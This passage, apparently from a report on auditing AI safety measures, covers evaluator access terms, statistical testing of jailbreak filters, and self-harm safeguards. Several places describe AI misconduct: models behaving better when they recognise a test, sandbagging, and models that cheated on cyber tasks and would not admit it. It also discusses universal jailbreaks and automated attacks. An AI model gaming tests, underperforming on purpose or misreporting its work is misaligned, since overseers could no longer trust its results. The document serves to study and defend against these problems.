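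| Access | Much the same tools as the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

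Apollo's scope matches access to claims as the first table suggests. It will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The claim about internal use, for example, depends on records of that use, and testing released models could not settle it.

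The other two assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. It may set its own priorities, but only within that run, so its findings will not automatically apply to other runs. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, and its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and it is indeed closer to consultancy than to an audit.

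OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. AI safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of this. Transluce itself rejects the comparison with employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but considers the promise unmet. Their criticism is fair, but a six-week check can still give a firm answer to a narrow question. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

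Two of OpenAI's conditions are more worrying than the short duration. Transluce may test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish the results. If a safeguard worked on released models and failed on that one, the public would read only about the success. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on the failure, but outsiders would not know that action was needed.

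Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But if a manager verbally told staff to skip a check, there may be no other evidence, and OpenAI could keep the fact out of the report by declining to attest. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

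### Proposals for common terms

No standard governs what embedded evaluators may see or how they report, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September. Evaluators have begun to draft their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under at OpenAI. The Forum has also issued *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* with a public letter, and Apollo has published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, has a white paper on embedded assessments.

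In its *Call for participants* of 27 November, the European Commission's AI Office cites all of these except AEF-1 and invites further proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. It gives the Forum's conditions and Apollo's principles as examples of what a proposal could cover. Evaluators have an interest in generous access, so it helps that the workshop will also draw on the views of AI companies.

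The AI Office asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether they should be present continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals. It also asks how evaluators could widen the scope partway through and who would resolve disputes. At OpenAI, Transluce can request more access, but the company decides. Transluce can take a disagreement to executives and then to the board's committee, so every stage of appeal is inside OpenAI. A public authority such as the AI Office would be a more credible arbiter.

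The AI Office also raises the possibility of telling evaluators in advance about new training methods. This may matter more than any single item on an access list, because an evaluator cannot request records of something it has never heard of. Staff who talk freely can tell evaluators about some of these methods, which is a good reason to include staff on the list even though their word is weak evidence.

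The AI Office asks what evaluators should be able to publish about their terms, their methods and any access they were refused. It also asks on what grounds, and for how long, a company might redact or delay a report, and how the report should mark what is missing. Current contracts differ on these points, so differences between METR's report on Anthropic and Transluce's on OpenAI will partly reflect different redaction rules.

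The workshop will also take up who is qualified to do this work and what safeguards their independence needs, which a later section covers.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons to worry about security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that held the weights of several companies' models would be a far more attractive target.

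Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this risk by having evaluators work on site, on company devices, so the weights and documents never leave the building. However, a company may be able to see what evaluators search for on its machines. Article 2 addresses this problem by letting the Commission have logging disabled. A contract could restrict who in the company may read the logs and bar the teams under assessment from seeing them.

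Trade secrets are harder to protect because auditors remember what they have read. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. The first method is well established in other fields. With the second, auditors have to trust the AI's output, so they should at least choose the questions and check a sample of the answers against the original material.

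Usage logs contain private conversations, including some about people's health. But auditors can test many claims without anyone reading the conversations. To check that Anthropic closes accounts within a day, an auditor needs an anonymous account number, the times of the flagged requests and the time of closure. If the auditor must read messages to check whether the filter flagged the right ones, it can read a sample with the names removed.

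The Frontier Model Forum adds that rerunning tests takes considerable time and computing power. It describes an approach in which assessors rerun only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This saves money, but assessors must rely on the company's own figures to choose which tests to rerun. Rerunning a few others at random would help guard against results that are reassuring but wrong. Companies can also cover some of the cost. OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing, for example, although Transluce takes no payment for its work.

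Companies also want time to act on what assessors find. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible when assessors find a working way to defeat the biology filter, because attackers could copy it. The delay should have a fixed limit, because otherwise the company could postpone bad news until it had replaced the model.

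Most of these concerns justify controls on where an auditor works and what it publishes, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding evidence from the auditor altogether.

### Recording what is missing

An auditor should distinguish evidence it never saw from evidence it saw but cannot publish. The auditor knows less if a company refuses access, but if the company only redacts the report, the auditor's conclusion may still be sound even though readers cannot check it.

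For refusals, Transluce has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A record for the biology filter might look like this:

| Request (invented) | Response | What the auditor did | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with the filter off | Declined | Tested the public version only | Reports how many testers succeeded, but not how much the filter reduced that number |
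| Opus 5 without its refusals | Declined | Asked the same tasks in different words | No conclusion on whether Opus 5 is able to do them |
| Times of flagged requests and account closures | Granted without names | Checked every closure in the period | Full conclusion on whether closures were on time |
| Interviews with reviewers | Granted, but the company would not attest to them | Compared what they said with written records | Covers only what the records confirm |

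A company may have a genuine security reason for refusing to provide evidence, so a refusal does not prove that the safeguard fails. But the auditor cannot accept the company's own assurance in place of the evidence. Under ISAE 3000, missing evidence limits the scope of the work. If the missing evidence could matter to users of the report, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion or disclaim one. In the example, the two refusals would rule out a general opinion that the filter reduces the risk, even if it did very well in the public tests.

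A company could avoid a qualified conclusion by agreeing on a narrower audit from the start. If Anthropic refused to switch the filter off and the contract then covered only the public product, the auditor could truthfully report that it had seen everything within the audit's scope. The record should include requests that the company turned down during negotiations.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model and judged the redactions by comparing the public version with the full one. It considered their scope, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest in transparency, and whether they were material. Materiality matters most to a reader, because removing even one number can make a report misleading if it is the only evidence against the company's claim, whereas pages of technical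 detail can sometimes be removed harmlessly.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from two METR reports dated 5 November 2026, which is broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions in both *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the second report, it also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

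In that assessment, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the confidential details might help competing developers move faster. That could itself increase the risk, so the concern is not purely commercial. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might read it differently if they could see it. Cotra's call for public evidence responds to this problem. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

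## Testing whether a safeguard works

Once the criteria and access are settled, an auditor can attack the safeguard and count how many attacks succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* outlines a general procedure in which a developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. The developer then lists the safeguards, documents evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute recommends that third parties gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.

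These steps suit any kind of misuse, so whoever tests a particular safeguard still has to choose the numbers. Suppose Anthropic had promised that its biology filter would miss no more than 5% of dangerous requests. An auditor sends 300 such requests, and none gets through. Even with no misses, the result may not support the 5% promise, depending on how the auditor wrote the requests.

### Defining a failure

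The auditor has to decide what counts as a miss before testing. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that testers should prioritize clear product safety specifications over abstract ethical principles, and should test whole systems. For the biology filter, the system includes the fallback model, Opus 5, so a dangerous answer from that model also counts as a miss.

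Anthropic's own researchers tested similar safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They compared four systems of classifiers that guard Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave testers eight questions and offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works across a whole subject. An AI grader scored each answer against a checklist based on what a model without safeguards had written. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's, and an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced more than five harmful answers.

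Two auditors could apply this definition and reach similar results, but its relevance depends on the attacker. An attack that produced five complete answers would not count as a high-risk vulnerability, although a trained virologist might need only one. The auditor therefore counts every harmful answer in the 300-request test as a miss.

Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful would exaggerate the danger. The AI Security Institute warns in its Frontier AI Trends Report that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information may be wrong or too advanced for a novice to use. Attacks can also make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack, but only to 49% under another. Since the loss of accuracy varies so much, an auditor has to grade the answers rather than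 assume that a successful attack yields poor ones.

### Measuring the risk with and without the filter

The auditor should first confirm that the filter is on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's classifiers had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. A test of the public product would probably not have revealed this. Cunningham and colleagues add that bugs in the surrounding software can have the same effect as a jailbreak. As a simple precaution, the auditor can use every route to the model to send a few requests that the filter should certainly catch, before and after the main test.

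The auditor then sends the same 300 requests to Fable 5 with the filter off. This measures what the filter adds and identifies requests that cannot test it. If the model gives a useful answer to only 200 requests without the filter, the other 100 would have produced no harmful answer whether or not the filter worked, so only 200 of the requests test the filter.

People who want to do harm can also use a search engine, so the comparison should include a group with internet access but no AI model. In one such comparison, the AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An auditor could add a group that uses the filtered model. If the filter works, that group should do little better than the internet-only group.

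### Choosing the requests

If a filter blocks all 300 requests in a test, the claim that it stops nearly all dangerous requests goes beyond that result, because it covers requests nobody sent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that people who quote attack success rates often slide from the test result to this kind of wider claim. To support the wider claim, testers must specify what counts as success, which population of harmful goals their requests represent, and under what conditions the attacker works.

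For the biology filter, biologists could list the dangerous tasks and have several people write requests for each. Anthropic should not see the list before the test. Cunningham and colleagues took a similar precaution in one experiment, using about 7,000 stored exchanges from testers whose work had never gone into the training data. But when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that gave the best result on those same exchanges. This makes the combination look better than it would on new attacks, though probably not by much, because equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

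### What 300 tests without a miss can establish

Let *p* be the filter's true miss rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A higher miss rate would produce no misses less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can give 1% as a 95% upper bound. When a large number of tests *n* produces no misses, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

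A safeguard that misses 1% of harmful attempts can still allow a lot of damage. If people made 10,000 such attempts a day, 100 would succeed.

The bound also depends on the tests being independent, and test requests rarely are. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording. If the filter catches one version, it will probably catch the others, so each variant adds less information than a new request would. With *m* variants per template and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, the effective number of tests is approximately:

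*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 30 templates, 10 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 300/5.5, or about 55. The bound rises to 3/55, or about 5.5%, which is above the promised limit.

| How the auditor wrote the 300 requests | Effective tests | Upper bound on misses | Possible successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated requests | 300 | 1% | 100 |
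| 100 templates, 3 variants each, correlation 0.5 | 150 | 2% | 200 |
| 30 templates, 10 variants each, correlation 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% | 550 |
| 30 templates, 10 variants each, correlation 1 | 30 | 10% | 1,000 |

An auditor therefore learns much more from new templates than from new variants. If the test finds no misses, the auditor can't use it to estimate the correlation. An older version of the filter that let some requests through could provide an estimate. Otherwise, the auditor should report the bound for several values of the correlation.

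### Safeguards in layers

Companies often argue that several imperfect safeguards add up to a strong one. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of dangerous requests, and Fable 5, which is trained to refuse such requests, also fails to refuse 10%. The share that gets past both is the classifier's miss rate multiplied by the share of the requests it misses that the model also fails to refuse. If the failures are independent, this is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the model fails to refuse half of what the classifier misses, it is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

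Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks might together miss 1% or 5%, depending on how much their failures overlap, and an auditor who tested each layer separately could not tell which. The auditor has to run both layers on the same requests and record what each one does. Failures are likely to overlap when a company trains both layers on the same data. Cunningham and colleagues compared separate classifiers with a probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activity. They found less overlap between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the larger of the separate classifiers also stopped the most attacks. The researchers had trained all of them on similar data, so different designs can reduce the overlap even when the training data is similar, but the results do not establish that the failures are independent.

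The order of the layers also matters. In Anthropic's final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the second classifier. This saves a lot of computation, but the second classifier never examines exchanges that the probe doesn't flag. It can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, so an auditor should not multiply the two miss rates to get the system's overall miss rate.

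### Attackers who search for a weakness

These bounds assume that real attempts resemble a random draw from the population the auditor tested. Skilled attackers instead search until something works, then use it again. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the filter. A random sample of 300 would miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who found it could succeed at almost every later attempt and share it with others. The 1% bound doesn't apply to such attackers, although it still gives some idea of how often careless or unskilled users would succeed.

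Testers can measure how much effort a skilled attacker needs to get past a safeguard. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the older system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the newer one's. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer, but it found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. A safeguard that takes a long time to break deters or delays attackers and gives the company a chance to notice them.

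Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how to turn testers' effort into evidence about risk in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. For each tester, they plot the number of dangerous requests fulfilled against the hours spent. The testers should be more skilled than the attackers of concern, who in this example are novices with less than $30,000, and should be paid more for doing more damage. If a tester does something that would get an account closed, the test continues so that closures don't keep interrupting the search for weaknesses in the filter. The time needed to obtain a new account, which a separate team measures, is added to the tester's total.

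The developer then compares the time needed to evade the safeguards with the time the model's help would save. If Fable 5 would save a novice 100 hours of work and getting past its safeguards takes 150, the novice gains nothing by trying. If evasion takes 10 hours, the novice saves 90. To calculate the overall risk, the developer also needs experts to estimate how long novices would keep trying, and the result depends on how accurate those estimates are. The result also changes if someone publishes a working attack, because others can then evade the safeguards in minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer's testers watch social media and black markets for new attacks.

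Totals of hours and attempts are less informative than these curves. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions. That is 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand attempts |
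|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The ranking is based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the two classifiers in sequence, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%. Even at the previous generation's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the data seem more conclusive than they are. Testers averaged more than 100 attempts an hour, so many attempts were presumably small variations. Sending more variations lowers the rate without any improvement in the safeguard. Anthropic also changed the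 rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between campaigns. The evidence suggests that the final system is hard to break, but doesn't show that it is harder to break than its immediate predecessor.

Total hours also don't show how long each person tried. Suppose 50 testers each spend 40 hours on the biology filter and none succeeds. That adds up to 2,000 hours, but it doesn't show what one person could do in 200. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 6% of similar people would succeed within 40 hours. To support a limit of 5%, the auditor would need at least 59 testers, none of whom succeeded.

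Measurements of effort can also go out of date quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and equalled it in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. In February, the AI Security Institute had introduced an automated method that defeats the best-defended systems. An auditor who reports that a filter withstood 40 hours of work should therefore specify which tools the testers had and record the computing cost as well as the hours. Anthropic's update does not include the computing cost, so it is hard to judge who else could afford the same attack.

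### Counting wrongful blocks

A limit on wrongful blocks needs a separate test that uses harmless requests. Developers can usually make a classifier stricter or more lenient, so comparing two classifiers' miss rates is fair only if both block harmless requests equally often. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations before measuring its misses.

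They then ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. An earlier paper had reported 0.38% for the original version of these classifiers. The new figure is an average over all requests, so the rate for a particular subject could be much higher. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the flags fell on those, the filter would stop 5% of biology questions. The researchers also noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The overall rate can therefore fall while the filter wrongly flags more of scientists' requests.

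The auditor should test Fable 5 on a separate sample of harmless biology questions, including clinical questions like the rare-disease cases that the model almost always refused in July. Suppose the August filter blocks 15 of 300 clinical questions, or 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%. If the company had promised to block no more than 5%, the auditor could not yet say whether the company had kept its promise. Before the test, experts in the field should decide which questions are harmless, because the company could otherwise reclassify an embarrassing block as justified.

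### Repeating the test after updates

When Anthropic retrained the filter on 7 August, earlier test results stopped applying to the version in use. Changing the fallback model, the classifier's strictness, the available tools or the routes to the model can have the same effect. A new attack method is also a reason to retest, even if the company has changed nothing. Auditors can't assume that a model with greater general ability resists attack better, because the AI Security Institute found almost no relation between the two (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect linear relation).

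Each retest needs both the original set of requests and a new one. The original set shows whether the update has reopened a gap that the company had closed. The new set is needed because the company may have trained the filter on the original one since the last test.

Small retests can easily fail to detect that a filter has become worse. Suppose the filter misses none of 300 requests before an update and 3 of 300 comparable ones after it. If the update made no difference, all three misses would still fall in the later test about one time in eight. The auditor should investigate the three misses but cannot conclude from the count alone that the filter has become worse.

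Clymer and colleagues propose testing safeguards for as long as a model is in use. Their hypothetical developer forecasts the risk a month ahead and repairs the safeguards, or restricts access, before the risk crosses the threshold. The month is a placeholder for however long repairs take. The speed of repair is therefore part of the safeguard, and an auditor would have to test it too, for example by reporting a new weakness and timing the company's response.

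### Errors in the test itself

Test software can contain mistakes that leave no trace in the results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded those they made while auditing five safety benchmarks on two AI models. Their method was to make small changes to the benchmark questions and check that scores moved only when they should. They identified five kinds of failure, each of which could also distort a test of the biology filter:

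| Failure | What happened in the self-audit | How it could affect the filter test (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that never reach the test | On two benchmarks, one type of edit never reached the model, so it had no effect on the scores | The software sends the original requests instead of the reworded ones, and the filter looks consistent |
| Misread answers | A program could read only 44% of one model's answers to a benchmark and marked the rest wrong | The program cannot read half the answers and counts them as refusals |
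| Scoring that departs from the benchmark's design | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant a strong preference for stereotypes | The program records blocks as misses and misses as blocks |
| Broken pairing | The software separated each question from its altered version when it calculated the margin of error | The auditor treats the runs with the filter on and off as if they used unrelated requests |
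| One score with two meanings | A model's answers did not change with people's demographic details, which could mean a fair model or a useless test | The filter blocks as many requests when users say they are doctors, which is right only if it should ignore such claims |

One of the scoring errors appeared while the researchers were fixing another fault. The scorer could not detect the words it was meant to find, so it defaulted to the most common answer and produced a result that looked normal. The researchers noticed the error only because they inspected the scorer's raw output.

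Li and colleagues also ran six checks on each of the ten pairs of model and benchmark. No pair could have reached the status they call "confirmatory", because they had not fully implemented two of the checks, so failing to reach it does not discredit the benchmarks. The study covers two small models and the researchers' own software. It shows that such errors happen and that a reader could not have found them in the published numbers, but it cannot establish how common they are.

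They ask auditors to publish a log of every error, including how they found it, which results it affected, what a reader would have wrongly believed, and how much the correction changed the results. This is a modest request, and it would help readers more than reporting results to another decimal place. Auditors can also look for errors deliberately. For the biology filter, biologists could give the grader 100 answers they already know are harmful. If the grader recognises only 80, it overlooks a fifth of the harmful answers that the filter misses, and the 1% bound from 300 independent tests becomes 1.25%. Rerunning the test can also catch mistakes, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that it can reveal a surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording.

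### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when tested than in use, the test can be invalid even if all the software works. Clymer and colleagues list as an assumption of their safety case that the model's behaviour in the evaluation is representative of its behaviour in use. For the biology filter, the concern applies mainly to the fallback model's trained refusals, since a separate classifier is probably less affected.

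An auditor can measure part of this effect by sending the model the same requests from a known test account and from ordinary accounts that give no hint of an evaluation. If the system gives harmful answers to none of the 300 requests from the test account but to 12 of the same requests from ordinary accounts, the auditor should use the 4% rate and investigate the difference. If the two results match, the model may still have recognised both as tests, perhaps from the requests themselves. Evidence from real use, which the next section covers, is the best check on this.

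A model that recognizes it is being tested can also distort the comparison without the filter. A model that deliberately underperformed would make the filter seem unnecessary, or a fallback model seem incapable of dangerous work. The AI Security Institute calls this sandbagging and reported limited evidence of it outside controlled experiments, but was concerned about future models.

AI systems that help run the test need checking too. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. An AI agent used to attack the biology filter might likewise find the answers in a file and report a success, or claim attempts it never made. The auditor should therefore check the agent's results against the complete record of what it did, because the agent's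 own account is not reliable.

### When two sound methods disagree

Before treating two results as a disagreement, an auditor should check that they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under one treatment against three-year survival under another. The same mistake is easy to make with published figures for AI safeguards. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that known attacks still succeed more than 1% of the time against Google DeepMind's classifiers for cyber misuse. Anthropic's final system had 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, or 0.0005%. The first figure is the success rate of known attacks and the second is the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, so an auditor can't divide one by the other and conclude that Google's safeguard is 2,000 times worse.

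Most of the apparent gap between Google's figure and Anthropic's comes from how each team counted. Google's figure concerns cyberattacks and counts stored attacks that succeed. Anthropic's concerns weapons and counts newly discovered methods that work on more than five of eight questions. When Anthropic's researchers tested a probe alone on stored attacks, about 1.4% succeeded, which is close to Google's figure.

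Two methods can address the same question and still produce different results. In the bounty for Anthropic's system of two classifiers in sequence, no attack got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Both methods are defensible, but publishing only the bounty result would have falsely reassured readers, while the experts' result alone would have hidden how much work the jailbreaks took.

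The auditor should run both methods on the same version of the safeguard, and should choose them before seeing any results. Otherwise the company could argue for whichever method favours it. If the methods represent different attackers, the auditor should report their results separately rather than averaging them. The bounty indicates what well-paid individuals can do, while the automated system indicates what a better-equipped attacker can do. Such an attacker will use whatever works best, so the less successful attack does not offset the more successful one.

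If the methods differ only in their assumptions, the auditor should report the whole range of results and identify the assumption responsible. In the 300-request test with 30 templates, an auditor who treats the requests as independent gets a bound of 1%, and one who assumes a correlation of 0.5 gets 5.5%. The promised limit of 5% lies between them, and the result changes from a pass to a fail at a correlation of about 0.44. To accept the company's claim, readers would have to believe that the correlation is below that level.

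If the auditor tested ten more templates with ten variants each and found no misses, the more cautious bound would fall to about 4%, and both methods would support the promise. If there is no time for more tests, the auditor has to reflect the disagreement in the conclusion.

Each extra method can widen the range of results, so a company or its critics could add methods until no conclusion was possible. Fixing the methods in advance prevents most of this, as does allowing only methods that a competent tester would defend without knowing the result. A wide range can still support a conclusion. If the filter's miss rate is 8% by one method and 30% by another, both results exceed the 5% limit the company promised.

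## Judging measures in the setting where they are used

A laboratory test measures how a safeguard handles messages a tester chose. Once the safeguard is in use, people write in their own way, and the outcome also depends on staff and the surrounding software. These differences matter a great deal for a chatbot's response to signs of self-harm, because the right response depends on who is writing, what they wrote earlier and who can help them.

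Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured one such difference in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. They wrote nine scenarios with three community mental health support workers, who also decided what a good response to each would be. All nine use the same 21-message conversation about everyday tasks, in which the user mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. None of the signs is a crisis by itself. In one version the user mentions all five in the last message, and in the other the user mentions them at different points in the conversation.

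Peart and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Llama 4 Maverick met the support workers' standards in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3% to 6% when the signs were spread out. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the ranges were 68% to 97% and 59% to 87%. Only three people set the standards, and real users do not follow a script. But both versions contained the same signs, so a test that used only the first would have greatly overstated how safe most of these models are for people who reveal distress gradually.

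### Why a good test result may not hold in use

People react to safeguards, and their reactions can change how well the safeguards work. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, which clinicians helped design. When the teenager pushed back against a refusal, the chatbots' failures to keep to limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Culture matters too. Peart and colleagues cite simulations in which the signs of suicide risk were specific to a culture. GPT-5 mentioned the risk in 41.7% of its responses, and two older models did so in less than 10%.

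Incentives also differ. A tester loses nothing by disclosing distress, whereas teenagers often fear that their parents will find out. A school with one counsellor has a reason to make its alerts less sensitive, because every false alarm takes up the counsellor's time.

A detector's flags can also be right far more often in one setting than in another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only 12% of its flags would be right. If the same detector were used in a school counselling service where 10% of pupils showed such signs, 91% of its flags would be right. Offering a helpline number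 to someone flagged by mistake does little harm, but calling the police might harm them. A flag could therefore justify contacting a responsible adult in the school service, but only offering a helpline number in the general assistant.

In a school, the chatbot's reply is only one step in getting help to a pupil. Suppose the detector catches 90% of disclosures, the software delivers 95% of the resulting alerts, staff open 80% of those in time, and they respond well to 90% of the ones they open. A pupil who discloses self-harm then gets proper help about 62% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9), although no single step looks alarming.

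An auditor should not stop checking once a company has promised human review, because staff may ignore alerts or rely on them too much. According to Mondaq's *UK Cabinet Office publishes new AI guidance and toolkits*, the Cabinet Office warns that everyday use by well-meaning staff can erode human oversight. Staff can also misjudge risk themselves. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. The study covered only people who died, so it does not measure how accurate staff are overall.

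Other failures occur at connections. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, distinguish those between the parts of one AI system, between the system and its surroundings, and between several AI systems. A school's alert could fail at any of them. The detector might receive only part of a long conversation, the email might go to someone who has left the school, or a second AI system that summarises conversations for staff might leave out the disclosure.

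### What the audit must establish

An audit of contextual risk management starts by comparing the supplier's description of the setting with records of use. If a supplier describes a homework helper as a tool for lessons, but a third of the conversations take place after 10 pm, the supplier has assessed the wrong situation. Forbidding emotional conversations in the terms of service doesn't excuse the supplier from assessing them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that carmakers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their cars even where a contract prohibits it.

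The auditor then checks whether the company identified everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. For a school chatbot, those people include the friend a pupil is worried about and the counsellor who receives alerts at night. They may also include a parent who is causing the pupil's distress, in which case an automatic message home could endanger the pupil.

Each measure has to address a risk present in the setting where it is used. Mock and colleagues tested a standing instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. Overall failures fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures concerning emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and to self-harm nearly 75% of the time. A supplier could truthfully report the overall improvement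 even though the instruction did almost nothing about the risk that a counselling service most needs to control.

Someone with the authority to accept the residual risk must also have accepted it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports criticism that current rules leave AI companies too much discretion over how much risk is acceptable. In a school, the supplier can estimate the risk but should not accept it on the pupils' behalf. The auditor should look for a dated decision by the school's leadership and check which figures they saw, because a head teacher who signed a form stating that "some risk remains" has not knowingly accepted a 38% chance that a disclosure goes without proper help.

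Finally, the auditor must check whether the organisation would notice a change, such as a new model version, a different group of users or a lost connection. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. A school needs to know what a distressed pupil would see if its chatbot lost access to its model.

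### One safeguard in two settings

The company behind a general assistant often doesn't know who could reach a user in danger. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that human reviewers could refer imminent threats against others to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

Schools in England have a designated safeguarding lead, a member of staff responsible for protecting pupils. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated in January 2026, products for pupils should detect distress, direct the pupil to human help and alert the safeguarding lead. Schools Week's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* describes the standards as non-statutory.

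A counselling chatbot conflicts with the standards, under which products should also avoid engaging pupils in conversations about personal or emotionally sensitive topics. An auditor should raise this conflict before testing anything. The school may need a simpler chatbot that books appointments and passes on urgent messages, or it may have good reasons to depart from the standards.

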